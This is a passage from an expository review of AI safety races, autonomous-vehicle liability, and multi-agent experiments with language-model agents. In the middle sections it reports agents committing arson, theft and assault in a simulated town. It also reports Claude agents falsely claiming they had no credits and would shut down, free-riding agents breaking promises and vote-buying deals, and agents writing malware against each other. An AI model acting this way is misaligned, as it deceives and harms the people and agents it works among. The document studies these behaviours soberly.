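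Conditional caution is also more useful in a long race, where losing the first round matters little. It does better than unconditional safety against unsafe rivals when they are unlikely to be exposed. When exposure is likely, a developer gains more by staying safe and taking the customers its rival loses.

### Developers with many rivals

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the developers on networks, where each one races against its neighbours and tends to copy those that earn more. A square grid, on which every developer has four rivals, gave almost the same results as a well-mixed population. There was much less unsafe development on networks where a few developers, called *hubs*, have far more rivals than the rest. These networks also had a smaller range of conditions in which safe development is better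 but unsafe development still wins, though that range did not disappear.

Hubs have this effect because the model adds up a developer's payoffs from all its races. When the risk is 50% and *s* = 1.5, a safe hub with 50 rivals, half of them safe, earns 25 × 50 = 1,250 per round. An unsafe developer with four safe rivals earns 4 × 75 = 300. The unsafe developer is therefore likely to copy the hub, even though it averages 75 per race and the hub averages 25. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoffs by its number of races, the advantage of uneven networks largely vanished.

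In other simulations, some of the best-connected developers were committed to always acting safely. In short races, a few of these developers sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. In long races, just one in a population of 1,000 was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, including some where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by supervising a few large companies. But the result assumes that a company with 50 rivals can win 50 separate prizes. That could be true of a company that sells in many markets, but not of one whose 50 rivals all compete for the same prize.

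### Bad publicity as a penalty

News coverage can expose unsafe products even without a regulator. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues model companies that make safe or unsafe products and users who may adopt them. In one setting, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The company earns 0.4 per adoption and pays 0.1 to make the product safe.

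Users can adopt every product, adopt none or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet is free, but its verdicts are no better than coin flips. The other costs the user 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, so its followers adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. Being safe therefore earns a company an extra 0.32 from each follower of the reliable outlet and nothing extra from other users. Safety costs the company 0.1, so at least 31% of users must follow that outlet to cover the cost.

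The same payoffs determine when following it is worthwhile.

| Share of products that are safe | Best choice for a user |
|---|---|
| Below 41% | Adopt nothing |
| 41% to 82% | Follow the reliable outlet |
| Above 82% | Adopt everything |

Good coverage can make most products safe, but users then stop paying for the news, companies cut corners again and the news regains its value. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found continuing cycles of this kind. They also tried about 1.17 million starting mixtures, of which 38.6% ended with every company unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In smaller simulated populations, where users and companies occasionally tried a strategy at random, cooperation recovered even from that state.

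All this depends on unsafe products harming the people who choose them. A user has little reason to pay for news about an agent that deletes only other people's files. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that their model does not cover harm to society at large.

### Liability and drivers' care

The law can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this as a game with three levels. A lawmaker decides how to divide the cost of crashes. A single manufacturer then chooses how careful to make its automated cars; better sensors make them more careful but cost more. Finally, human drivers choose how careful to be when they meet one.

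Let *A* be the car's care and *H* the driver's. After a crash, the driver pays this share of the loss:

*kA*/(*kA* + *H*).

The lawmaker chooses *k*, the ratio of the standard for people to the standard for automated cars. If both parties take equal care, the human driver pays half when *k* = 1, a sixth when *k* = 0.2 and five sixths when *k* = 5.

In the main example, the chance of a crash is 1/(10*A* + 10*H* + 1), and each crash causes a loss of 20 − 5*A* − 5*H*. Taking care costs the driver 1/(1 − *H*/2) − 1. The driver chooses *H* to minimize this cost plus the expected share of crash losses. The table gives the solution for *k* = 1, starting from the level of care that two human drivers take with each other.

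| Car's care | Driver's care | Chance of a crash | Chance if the driver's care stayed at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.50 | 0.32 | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Drivers take less care because a careful car already prevents many of the crashes their own care would have prevented. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In the last row, this effect cancels about a fifth of the safety gain, but the road still becomes safer.

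In the full game, the manufacturer makes its cars more careful as their share of traffic rises to about 70%, and human drivers respond by taking less care around them. Total crashes fall throughout. Di and colleagues also tried a manufacturer that gives far more weight to the cost of sensors. Its cars are much less careful than people, and the road is more dangerous than it was without them until they make up about 40% of traffic. Risk can therefore peak partway through a transition if the new cars are the reckless ones.

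The liability rule affects drivers partly through the manufacturer. If the car's care stays at 1.00, the driver's care is 0.40 when *k* = 0.2, 0.50 when *k* = 1 and 0.49 when *k* = 5. Making the rule stricter for drivers by raising *k* above 1 has almost no direct effect on their care, because a driver who must pay for nearly everything can do little to reduce that share by driving well. But when *k* = 5, the manufacturer saves money by making its cars less careful, and drivers take more care to compensate. When *k* = 0.2, it makes very careful cars, and drivers take less care.

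Di and colleagues found that the rule with the lowest total cost of crashes and precautions is stricter with people while automated cars are a minority, and stricter with the cars after that. When crashes also deter buyers, the share of automated cars settles at 36% with *k* = 0.2, 32% with the lowest-cost rule and 28% with *k* = 5. Crashes are rarest with *k* = 0.2, and the total cost is only slightly above the minimum. In this version of the model, holding automated cars to a tougher standard than people helps cautious cars spread, because cars that crash less sell better.

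Separate lanes prevent crashes between people and automated cars, but because the manufacturer no longer pays for such crashes, it makes its cars less careful. In the model, separate lanes increase the total number of crashes until automated cars make up about 60% of traffic, although they always reduce the total cost. Counting only mixed meetings would not reveal this increase.

### Driving styles on sale

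Waymo and Tesla have both had to choose how assertive their cars should be. Waymo's Chris Ludwick said that the company needed a more assertive style to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, as Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery van, for example. One regular passenger, who recalls being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. She now takes them there, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her.

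Other people bear some of the risk. When a Waymo starts to roll before a pedestrian has fully cleared a crosswalk, the passenger saves a second or two and the pedestrian has a smaller margin of safety, but only the passenger is Waymo's customer. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes this as technically against the rules, but enforcement was weak. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. The chance of exposure in the race model would have little effect in such a case, because the company was caught but paid no fine.

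Tesla lets owners choose from several speed profiles for its Full Self-Driving system, which a person must supervise in privately owned cars. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World column, reports that only "Sloth" kept to the speed limit in the columnist's tests. "Chill" went slightly over, and "Standard", which sounds like the default, went fast enough to earn a ticket. "Hurry" and "Mad Max" were faster still. An earlier version let owners adjust the speed with a scroll wheel, but now they can choose only from the dispositions Tesla offers.

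According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla advertised the Mad Max profile as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information in October 2025, but said that the driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the agency had already begun investigating 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

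That division of responsibility gives Tesla less reason to slow its cars down. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that owners get the speeding tickets and are unhappy about it. The incentive resembles the one in Di and colleagues' model at *k* = 5, where the manufacturer spends less on care because someone else pays, although the model has no owner who supervises an automated car.

The regulator's questions do not seem to have ended the speeding. A Belgian road-safety group found that the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels, according to Sinkewicz's *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (2026). In October 2026, American regulators began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits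 in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. The agency held private owners responsible, but that would be harder with robotaxi passengers because they are not driving.

There is little direct evidence beyond anecdotes on whether buyers want a cautious car, and the anecdotes conflict. The passenger who avoided Waymos disliked getting stuck, which is different from wanting the car to take risks. Tesla's records of which profiles owners use would be more informative, especially if they showed whether owners switch to Sloth after a ticket, but they would not show what pedestrians prefer. Di and colleagues suggest that some buyers might accept a less careful car if it were cheaper, but they do not model this.

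### How much depends on assumed payoffs

The strongest objection to these models is that the modellers chose the payoffs. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to obtain. Their conditions for short races depend only on the speed advantage and the risk of disaster, so applying them doesn't require knowing the size of the prize. But neither quantity has an agreed estimate, and the results also depend on how the payoffs are structured.

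In their model, a safe developer that faces an unsafe rival wins nothing even if the rival's project ends in disaster. If the safe developer could instead finish and collect the prize after such a disaster, its payoff against an unsafe rival would rise from 0 to 100*r*. With *s* = 1.5, safety would then become the likelier winner at a risk of 54% instead of 78%. At a risk of 60%, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to hawk-dove, and the population would settle at 75% safe. This plausible change therefore removes more than half of the range of risks in which safety is better but loses. But a disaster that ruined the whole industry would leave no prize to collect.

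Di and colleagues tried to match their model to data, but the match is poor. They estimate the crash rate between human drivers by dividing 69 crashes by 8,295 recorded incidents, which gives 0.008, but they report 0.08. The 7.6% in the main example is close to that mistaken figure. For automated cars, they divide Waymo's 25 collisions by 9,359 disengagements, when a person had to take over. Incidents and disengagements are different, so the two rates are not comparable even after correcting the decimal point.

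In the model's main example, even the most careful car possible could only halve the chance of a crash, whereas Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles were later about 82% below the human level. The model uses one number for both care and sensor quality, so it cannot represent a car that becomes safer through better perception while driving more assertively. The manufacturer in the model also loses nothing when a car is slow or holds up traffic, although Waymo gave those problems as its reason for changing its driving style.

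The prediction that drivers take less care around careful cars has better support, at least for the aggressive drivers in the Penn State simulator. Di and colleagues assume that drivers are still as careful as usual around other people. The robot-car experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because the habit of not giving way persisted after the automatic steering ended. If such habits carry over on real roads, a liability rule that covers only crashes with automated cars will miss part of the harm.

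## Language-model agents in mixed company

A developer can train an agent to be cautious, but the agent will share networks with other companies' agents and may behave differently around them. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put language-model agents in small groups, some mixed and some all alike. They provide evidence on which agents gained, how much harm the group did and which agents changed their behavior. None measures caution directly. The nearest substitutes are how often an agent breaks rules against violence and theft, how much it gives to a common fund, and how readily it leaves a scarce resource to others.

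### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and earns more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also punch a neighbour, steal up to ten credits from it or set fire to a building. The instructions describe all three as crimes.

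The team ran the same town with five populations. Four each used a single model, and the fifth mixed two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The crime counts in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a page by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform.

| Population | Crimes | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
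| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

A low crime count is a poor measure of how well a population does. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected their own energy and died. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes, and all of them survived.

Akkil and colleagues ran each population several times and report one representative run. They say the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied. For the reported run, the paper attributes 237 violations to the agents in the mixed town, while the company gives 352. The paper also gives two different totals for one agent's arson attacks, 28 and 56.

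### Which agents changed in the mixed town

The table shows violations as a percentage of everything the agents did.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |

Grok's behavior changed most. Its three agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok town's rate. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a calmer majority restrained them. Another possibility is that three Grok agents among ten had fewer chances to start a feud with each other. On the first day in the all-Grok town, one agent punched another, the victim hit back at once, and within 90 minutes the quarrel included theft and threats. The two rates also cover different periods and different agent roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator.

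The Gemini average combines agents that behaved very differently. Two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third, Anchor, committed three, although its role description instructed it to provoke conflict, with physical confrontation as one suggested method. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%, so knowing which model they ran on would not have been enough to predict either agent's behaviour.

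The most widely repeated claim about the experiment is Emergence AI's statement that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed company. DigiconAsia repeated the claim, but Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported the crime counts without it.

The paper records three violations by the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down its home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The claim describes what happened accurately but is misleading about how much happened. All three violations were part of one quarrel, so the comparison is between one outbreak in the mixed town and none in the all-Claude town. Chance could easily produce that difference.

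Kade stole from Flora in retaliation for harm Flora had done to it, so the thefts are weak evidence that Kade had picked up a general habit of coercion. They resemble conditional caution because they depended on Flora's behaviour, but they broke the rules and did not stop Flora's arson, which burned 12 buildings on the twelfth day.

Claude agents also behaved worse in one respect when they lived only with other Claude agents. In the all-Claude town, agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, although the town's records showed they had some left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town. Many were the same plea sent to several agents. The all-Grok town had roughly as many per day, with four in about four days. In the mixed town, the team confirmed 12 deceptions of various kinds, of which ten came from Gemini agents and none from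 Claude agents.

Peaceful behaviour in one setting is also a poor predictor of behaviour in another. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which three groups of Claude agents with conflicting goals attacked each other while competing for space on the same system.

### Free-riders among cooperators

The town has so many interacting parts that it is hard to tell why an agent changed. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler setting called the Hierarchical Game. Like Hintze and Adami's simulation, it is a public goods game for groups of five. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to contribute. The multiplier is 1.6, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent is instructed to maximise its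 own earnings.

The table shows how groups of agents running the same model behaved without a manager, first with no messages and then with public and private ones. Each cell gives the percentage of turns on which an agent contributed anything, followed by the average contribution out of 20.

| Model | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 9.95 | 100%, 10.0 |
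| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 12.0 | 93%, 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 8.4 | 100%, 15.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16%, 1.5 | 95%, 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0 | 62%, 5.7 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a player that gives one token counts the same as a player that gives all 20. GPT-4o's near-perfect score means it almost always gave something, and it typically gave half its tokens. The scores also changed substantially when the researchers repeated the no-message condition. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 96% to 55.5%, and DeepSeek's rose from 64% to 97%.

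Qwen changed most when it was grouped with cooperative agents. In a group with four Claude agents and no manager, the cooperation rate was 99.5% over 20 rounds, and the average contribution was 19.5 tokens. These agents could exchange messages, so the fair baseline is the 62% cooperation rate of all-Qwen groups with messaging, not their 0% rate without it.

The researchers also tested groups of five different models, leaving out one of the six each time. Without a manager, the group that left out Qwen cooperated 99.5% of the time. The four groups that contained both Qwen and Grok cooperated 80.5% to 90% of the time, and both models' contributions declined towards zero by the last round.

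Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. The group without Grok complicates this conclusion, because Qwen was its only habitual defector, yet its cooperation rate was only 85.5%. Qwen alone could account for that figure by giving nothing on 29 of its 40 turns. The evidence for containing one defector therefore comes from a group of four Claude agents, and the result may depend on how those agents behave as much as on how many there are. Each of these groups also played only two games.

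### What a manager adds

In other versions of the game, one agent acts as manager and sees what everyone contributed. The manager can spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent takes three from the target. A player gains 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20, so the manager can make this unprofitable by spending five tokens to take away 15. The budget is enough to deter two players who contribute nothing.

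All six groups of different models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time when they had an elected manager. Without one, the five groups that contained Qwen cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less. This is the clearest evidence for the manager's effect, because agents could exchange messages in both conditions.

In the paper, Grok's cooperation rose from 16% in groups without messages or a manager to 100% in groups with both, but messages alone had already raised it to 95%. Similarly, Qwen cooperated 62% of the time with messages but no manager, and 56% to 76% of the time under a manager from its own model. Qwen also kept making promises and breaking them.

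The possibility of punishment may matter more than punishment itself. In another set of games, a permanent manager from one model supervised four workers from another. Workers cooperated at least 91% of the time, and the records show no punishments or rewards. The manager still affected how much workers gave. Claude workers contributed almost 20 tokens under a Grok manager and 10 under a Qwen manager, though both groups count as 100% cooperative.

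### Who gained

The game's payoff rule shows what a cooperative agent can lose. In the table, each player gives either all of its tokens or none.

| Players who give all 20 | Each giver ends with | Each withholder ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 0 | | 20 |

A lone withholder exploits the other four, but each of them still ends with more than the 20 tokens they would have if nobody gave anything. With two withholders, the three givers each end with fewer than 20. This may help explain why cooperation survives one withholder more easily than two, although the experiment did not test this.

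Qwen gained little from the four Claude agents. If they gave all their tokens, the group's average implies that Qwen gave about 17.5 and earned only 1.7 tokens a round more than it would have by giving everything.

Recognising a cooperative opponent made little difference either. Cooperation hardly changed when Seyedin and colleagues revealed which model each player was or, in other games, told agents that their opponents were people or AI systems. By contrast, the people in Karpus and colleagues' experiments exploited AI agents more than they exploited other people. But the language-model groups had elected managers and were already cooperating nearly all the time, so there was little existing exploitation that the information could increase.

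Bargaining gives a pushy agent more direct ways to take money from an obliging one, such as the false pleas for credits in the simulated towns. In the all-Grok town, an agent with about 15 credits told others that it was dying and asked for one. Agents could avoid losing credits to such bluffs by ignoring every plea, but they might then let a neighbour die. Their instructions partly protected them by listing roughly how many credits each resident had.

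Deals that relied on trust were unreliable in both experiments. In the Hierarchical Game, agents promised rewards for votes to make them manager. Of the deals the researchers could trace, both sides kept 18%, voters broke 39%, and managers broke 33%. If managers broke deals only after the voter had delivered, voters who kept their side received the reward about a third of the time. In the all-Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns. An agent that delivers first therefore takes a considerable risk, which it could reduce by asking for payment in advance or trading in small steps.

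An obliging agent can also lose out without any bargaining. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents shared a resource, such as power, that could serve only one or two of them at a time. In each round, every agent either asked for a unit or stayed away. If too many asked, the system overloaded and no agent received anything. Some agents were instructed to be cautious and avoid crowds, and others to be optimistic or to follow trends.

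The researchers sorted 154 agents into three clusters by their behaviour. The share of rounds in which an agent received a unit is the share in which it requested one and there was no overload.

| Cluster | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a unit received | Longest wait, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% | 2% | 73.5 |
| Opportunistic | 85% | 11% | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 59% | 38% | 10.6 |

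Conservative agents received almost no units, and three of them received none in 100 rounds. Most agents instructed to be cautious fell into this cluster. Agents that asked all the time did not do much better, because they kept overloading the system. The agents that asked in a little over half of the rounds received the most. But these averages come from groups with different capacities and numbers of rounds, so they do not show that aggressive agents took units from conservative ones.

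The scoring also makes the conservative agents' position look better than it was. An agent gained a point for receiving a unit or for staying away during an overload, and lost a point otherwise. In a system that overloads 80% of the time, an agent that never requests a unit gains 0.6 points a round on average, even though a factory relying on it would get no electricity.

### How much harm the group did

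In Mori and Johnson's experiment, the instructions that left agents short of power also reduced overloads. When three agents shared a single unit, groups of only cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for agents told to do the opposite of the crowd, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. Three agents that each asked for power at random a third of the time would cause an overload in 26% of rounds, so the cautious agents' reasoning gave no measurable advantage over chance in avoiding overloads.

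The mixed town had fewer rule violations but more deaths than its models' behavior in single-model groups would suggest, so whether mixing reduced harm depends on which harm is counted. If every agent had broken the rules at its model's single-model rate, the same number of actions would have produced about 385 violations instead of 237. Most of the reduction came from Grok. If every agent had survived as its model did in a single-model group, the two Claude and three Gemini agents would have lived, but only three agents in the mixed town did.

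Akkil and colleagues did not run a mixed town without Claude agents, so their results do not show whether those agents caused the lower number of violations. They note that crime in the mixed town levelled off and suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. According to Emergence AI, crime levelled off when seven agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

Two of the three survivors were apparently the Claude agents, which together published a letter welcoming a fourth resident. If so, Claude's share of the population rose from 20% to 67% without any new Claude agents. It is unclear whether caution helped them survive, because an agent could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

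Caution can also cause harm when a group must harvest a resource to survive. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a lake whose fish breed between rounds. Agents decide how hard to fish, eat a fixed amount and starve if they run out. They can punish each other at some loss to themselves, see how others are doing and vote on a shared rule. Each agent starts with either an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant.

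The fish grow back by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) each round, where *R* is the number left after fishing, *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, so the largest sustainable catch is *rK*/4 a round. For a lake that can hold 1,000 fish, that is 50 in the harsh setting (*r* = 0.2) and 150 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6).

The researchers measured how long a group lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved. They first tested simple programmed agents. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh setting, and groups that were half altruistic and half selfish lasted longest in the rich one. Altruistic groups of language models also lasted longer in the harsh setting, but only if the models were larger. Smaller models soon overfished, regardless of the principle they began with. In the rich setting, smaller models did better with selfish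 principles, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Mixed groups of language models no longer had a consistent advantage.

In both settings, the proportion of altruists explained only about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted. The choice of model explained 6% in the harsh setting and 28% in the rich one. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether selfish agents ate better than altruistic ones within the mixed groups, so the study provides little evidence about exploitation.

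A comparison across several models tested what helps good habits take hold. Groups that voted on a rule but could not see how well others were doing lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could see this but not vote lasted about 18, and groups that could do neither lasted 16. An agent that copies a successful neighbour may be copying one that overfishes, because overfishing brings high returns until the fish run out.

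### The same agents under different rules

A rule about who bears a loss can change how much harm a group does, even when the agents stay the same. Chen (2026) tested this in *Institutional Red-Teaming* with groups of three agents, all running the same model. The agents hold unequal amounts of money and must together put enough into a fund within three rounds. If the fund is still short at the end, every remaining agent is eliminated. Under four of the five rules, one agent is also eliminated after each earlier round in which the fund falls short. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated for three of the seven models tested.

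| Who is eliminated early | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agent the others vote out | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other six models did best when no agent faced early elimination. An operator who chose the safest rule for one model and then switched models could therefore make the system much more dangerous.

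Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations tested. This rule especially penalizes generous agents, because giving a lot may make them the poorest. If the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10, the two richer agents can cover the whole amount. But if nobody gives anything in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two can still fill the fund afterwards.

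Telling agents who would lose encouraged this behaviour. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions said that the poorest would lose, and 22% of the time when they left this out, although the payoffs were identical. Leaving it out helped less in three-round games, where the poorest agent was still eliminated 65% of the time, because agents could work out the rule from the first elimination. Hiding which agent will bear a loss may therefore protect that agent only until others have seen the rule applied.

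Chen's groups never mixed models, so the results cannot show whether a cautious model would fare worse beside a reckless one. They do show why a result from one mixed group may not hold in another with different rules. In the simulated towns, for example, the instructions called punching a crime but also listed it as a way to regain influence. If they hadn't listed it, the same agents might have thrown fewer punches.

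### What groups of three to ten agents can show

The four Claude agents show that a model that gives nothing among its own kind can give nearly everything in a different group. Kade shows that an agent with no violations in one population can retaliate in another. The groups are too small to estimate how often either happens.

The number of independent groups matters more than the number of actions. The mixed town produced thousands of actions, but they all came from one run, in which an early fire could affect everything that followed. Even several runs leave much to chance, since a population that collapsed in half of all runs would still get through three without a collapse one time in eight. Each unmanaged group in the Hierarchical Game played only two games, which provide even less evidence.

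Small groups also make it hard to locate a threshold. In a group of five, replacing one agent changes the cautious share by 20 percentage points. The influence threshold calculated for stop-and-go traffic was about 6.6%. An effect with a threshold that low would appear with the first cautious agent, so the experiment could not distinguish a threshold of one in five from one in fifteen. Small groups also give agents few chances to avoid each other, choose partners or form clusters, all of which can protect cautious agents in larger populations.

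A more informative version of the town would keep the roles and rules fixed and vary the number of Claude agents from none to ten, with many runs at each level. It would also have to fill the remaining places with the same mixture of other models each time. Otherwise, crime might fall only because the town contained fewer agents like Flora.

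## Tipping points among language-model agents that copy each other

The adoption threshold depends on payoffs, but agents may also copy the majority regardless of payoff. If 80% of coding agents skip their tests, a newcomer that follows the majority will skip them too, even if testing would give it a higher payoff. The relevant threshold is then the conformity tipping point, the number of committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

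### Conventions among people and models

Researchers often study conformity through naming conventions, because no name is better than another as long as everyone uses the same one. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

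The confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25% of members and succeeded in the five where they made up 25% or more. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In the failed groups, an average of only 6% of ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

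A committed quarter of a group can convert the rest because people remember only a limited number of partners. Suppose each person remembers the last 12 and uses the name that most of them used. If 15% of the group is committed to a new name and nobody else uses it yet, the chance that at least seven of the 12 used it is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70, and each convert raises it for everyone else. In a model of this kind, which Centola and colleagues fitted to their participants' behaviour, the tipping point for a large population is 24.3%. They warn that 25% is not a universal value.

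The measured tipping threshold also depends on how long researchers observe the population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that move around a network while ordinary agents follow their local majority. In many settings the whole population eventually converted, so a larger committed minority mainly sped up the conversion.

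Language models playing the same kind of game also have tipping points, but theirs vary far more. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 or 48 agents, each group running one of four models. An agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 otherwise, and it could see its last three or five interactions, depending on the model. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%.

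Much of this range arises because some names were easier to dislodge than others. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the weaker of two names even without any committed agents. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which name was weaker, because the model chose the letters Q and M about equally often on its first move. A preference for M appeared only by the third interaction, once agents had a history of successes and failures to respond to.

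Critics objected that such results could reflect what the models had read about these experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites, as evidence against this, the group preferences that emerged from individually unbiased agents. The range of tipping points also casts doubt on the objection, because a model reciting the published result should tip at about 25%.

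### The pull of the majority and a model's own leaning

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a prompt that mentioned no reward. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to coffee versus tea. An agent saw a list of each other agent's opinion and replied with the one it wanted to support. It had no memory, even of its own previous answer.

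Let *m* be the fraction of agents supporting the first opinion minus the fraction supporting the second, so that *m* is 1 or −1 when all agree and 0 when they are evenly split. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed one S-shaped curve for almost every model and pair:

*P*(*m*) = ½(tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1).

Here β is the strength of the majority's pull, and *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours the first opinion. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but 6% of the time when 90% of them support the second.

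A population can therefore get stuck on the opinion that its members favour less. If agents keep updating, *m* settles where it reproduces itself:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose again that β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, and that 90% of agents start with the second opinion. Its support rises to about 96% and stays there. If *h* is 0.3 instead, its support falls slowly and then rapidly, until nearly every agent holds the first opinion.

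The boundary between these outcomes follows from the slope of the curve. A stuck state survives small disturbances only if a change in the majority produces a smaller change in the agents' choices, which means a slope below 1. At a point where *m* reproduces itself, the slope is β(1 − *m*²). The stuck state is about to vanish when this equals 1, so *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting that value into the equation for *m* and solving for *h* gives the largest leaning that a population can be stuck against:

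*h*<sub>max</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

If β is 1 or less, the slope never exceeds 1 and no population can get stuck. At β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

| Pull of the majority, β | Largest leaning, *h*<sub>max</sub> | How often such an agent picks its favoured option in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
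| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

The last column shows why a test of individual preferences can be misleading. With β = 5, agents in a divided group almost always choose the favoured option, but a large enough majority for the other option can still keep them choosing it.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When they tested the boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the less favoured opinion, it correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed stuck from those for which they recovered. Larger models usually followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family.

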